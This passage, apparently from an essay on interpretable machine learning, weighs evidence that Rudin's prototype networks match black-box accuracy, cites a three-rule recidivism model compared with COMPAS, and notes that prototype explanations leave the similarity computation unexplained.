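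Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from, although they are harder to train. She helped develop them, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Keeping Parts Honest*, whose model also divides its decisions among parts, provides some further support with 92 percent accuracy on birds. Rudin's broader evidence that interpretable models need not be less accurate comes mostly from tabular data. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs. This is weak evidence about photographs, where the inputs are pixels rather than meaningful quantities such as age.

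The exact sum also leaves part of the decision unexplained, because a deep network still computes each similarity. A prototype shows which two patches match but not why. In the earlier spotted catbird example, researchers had to alter one property at a time to find out, as they would for an ordinary classifier.
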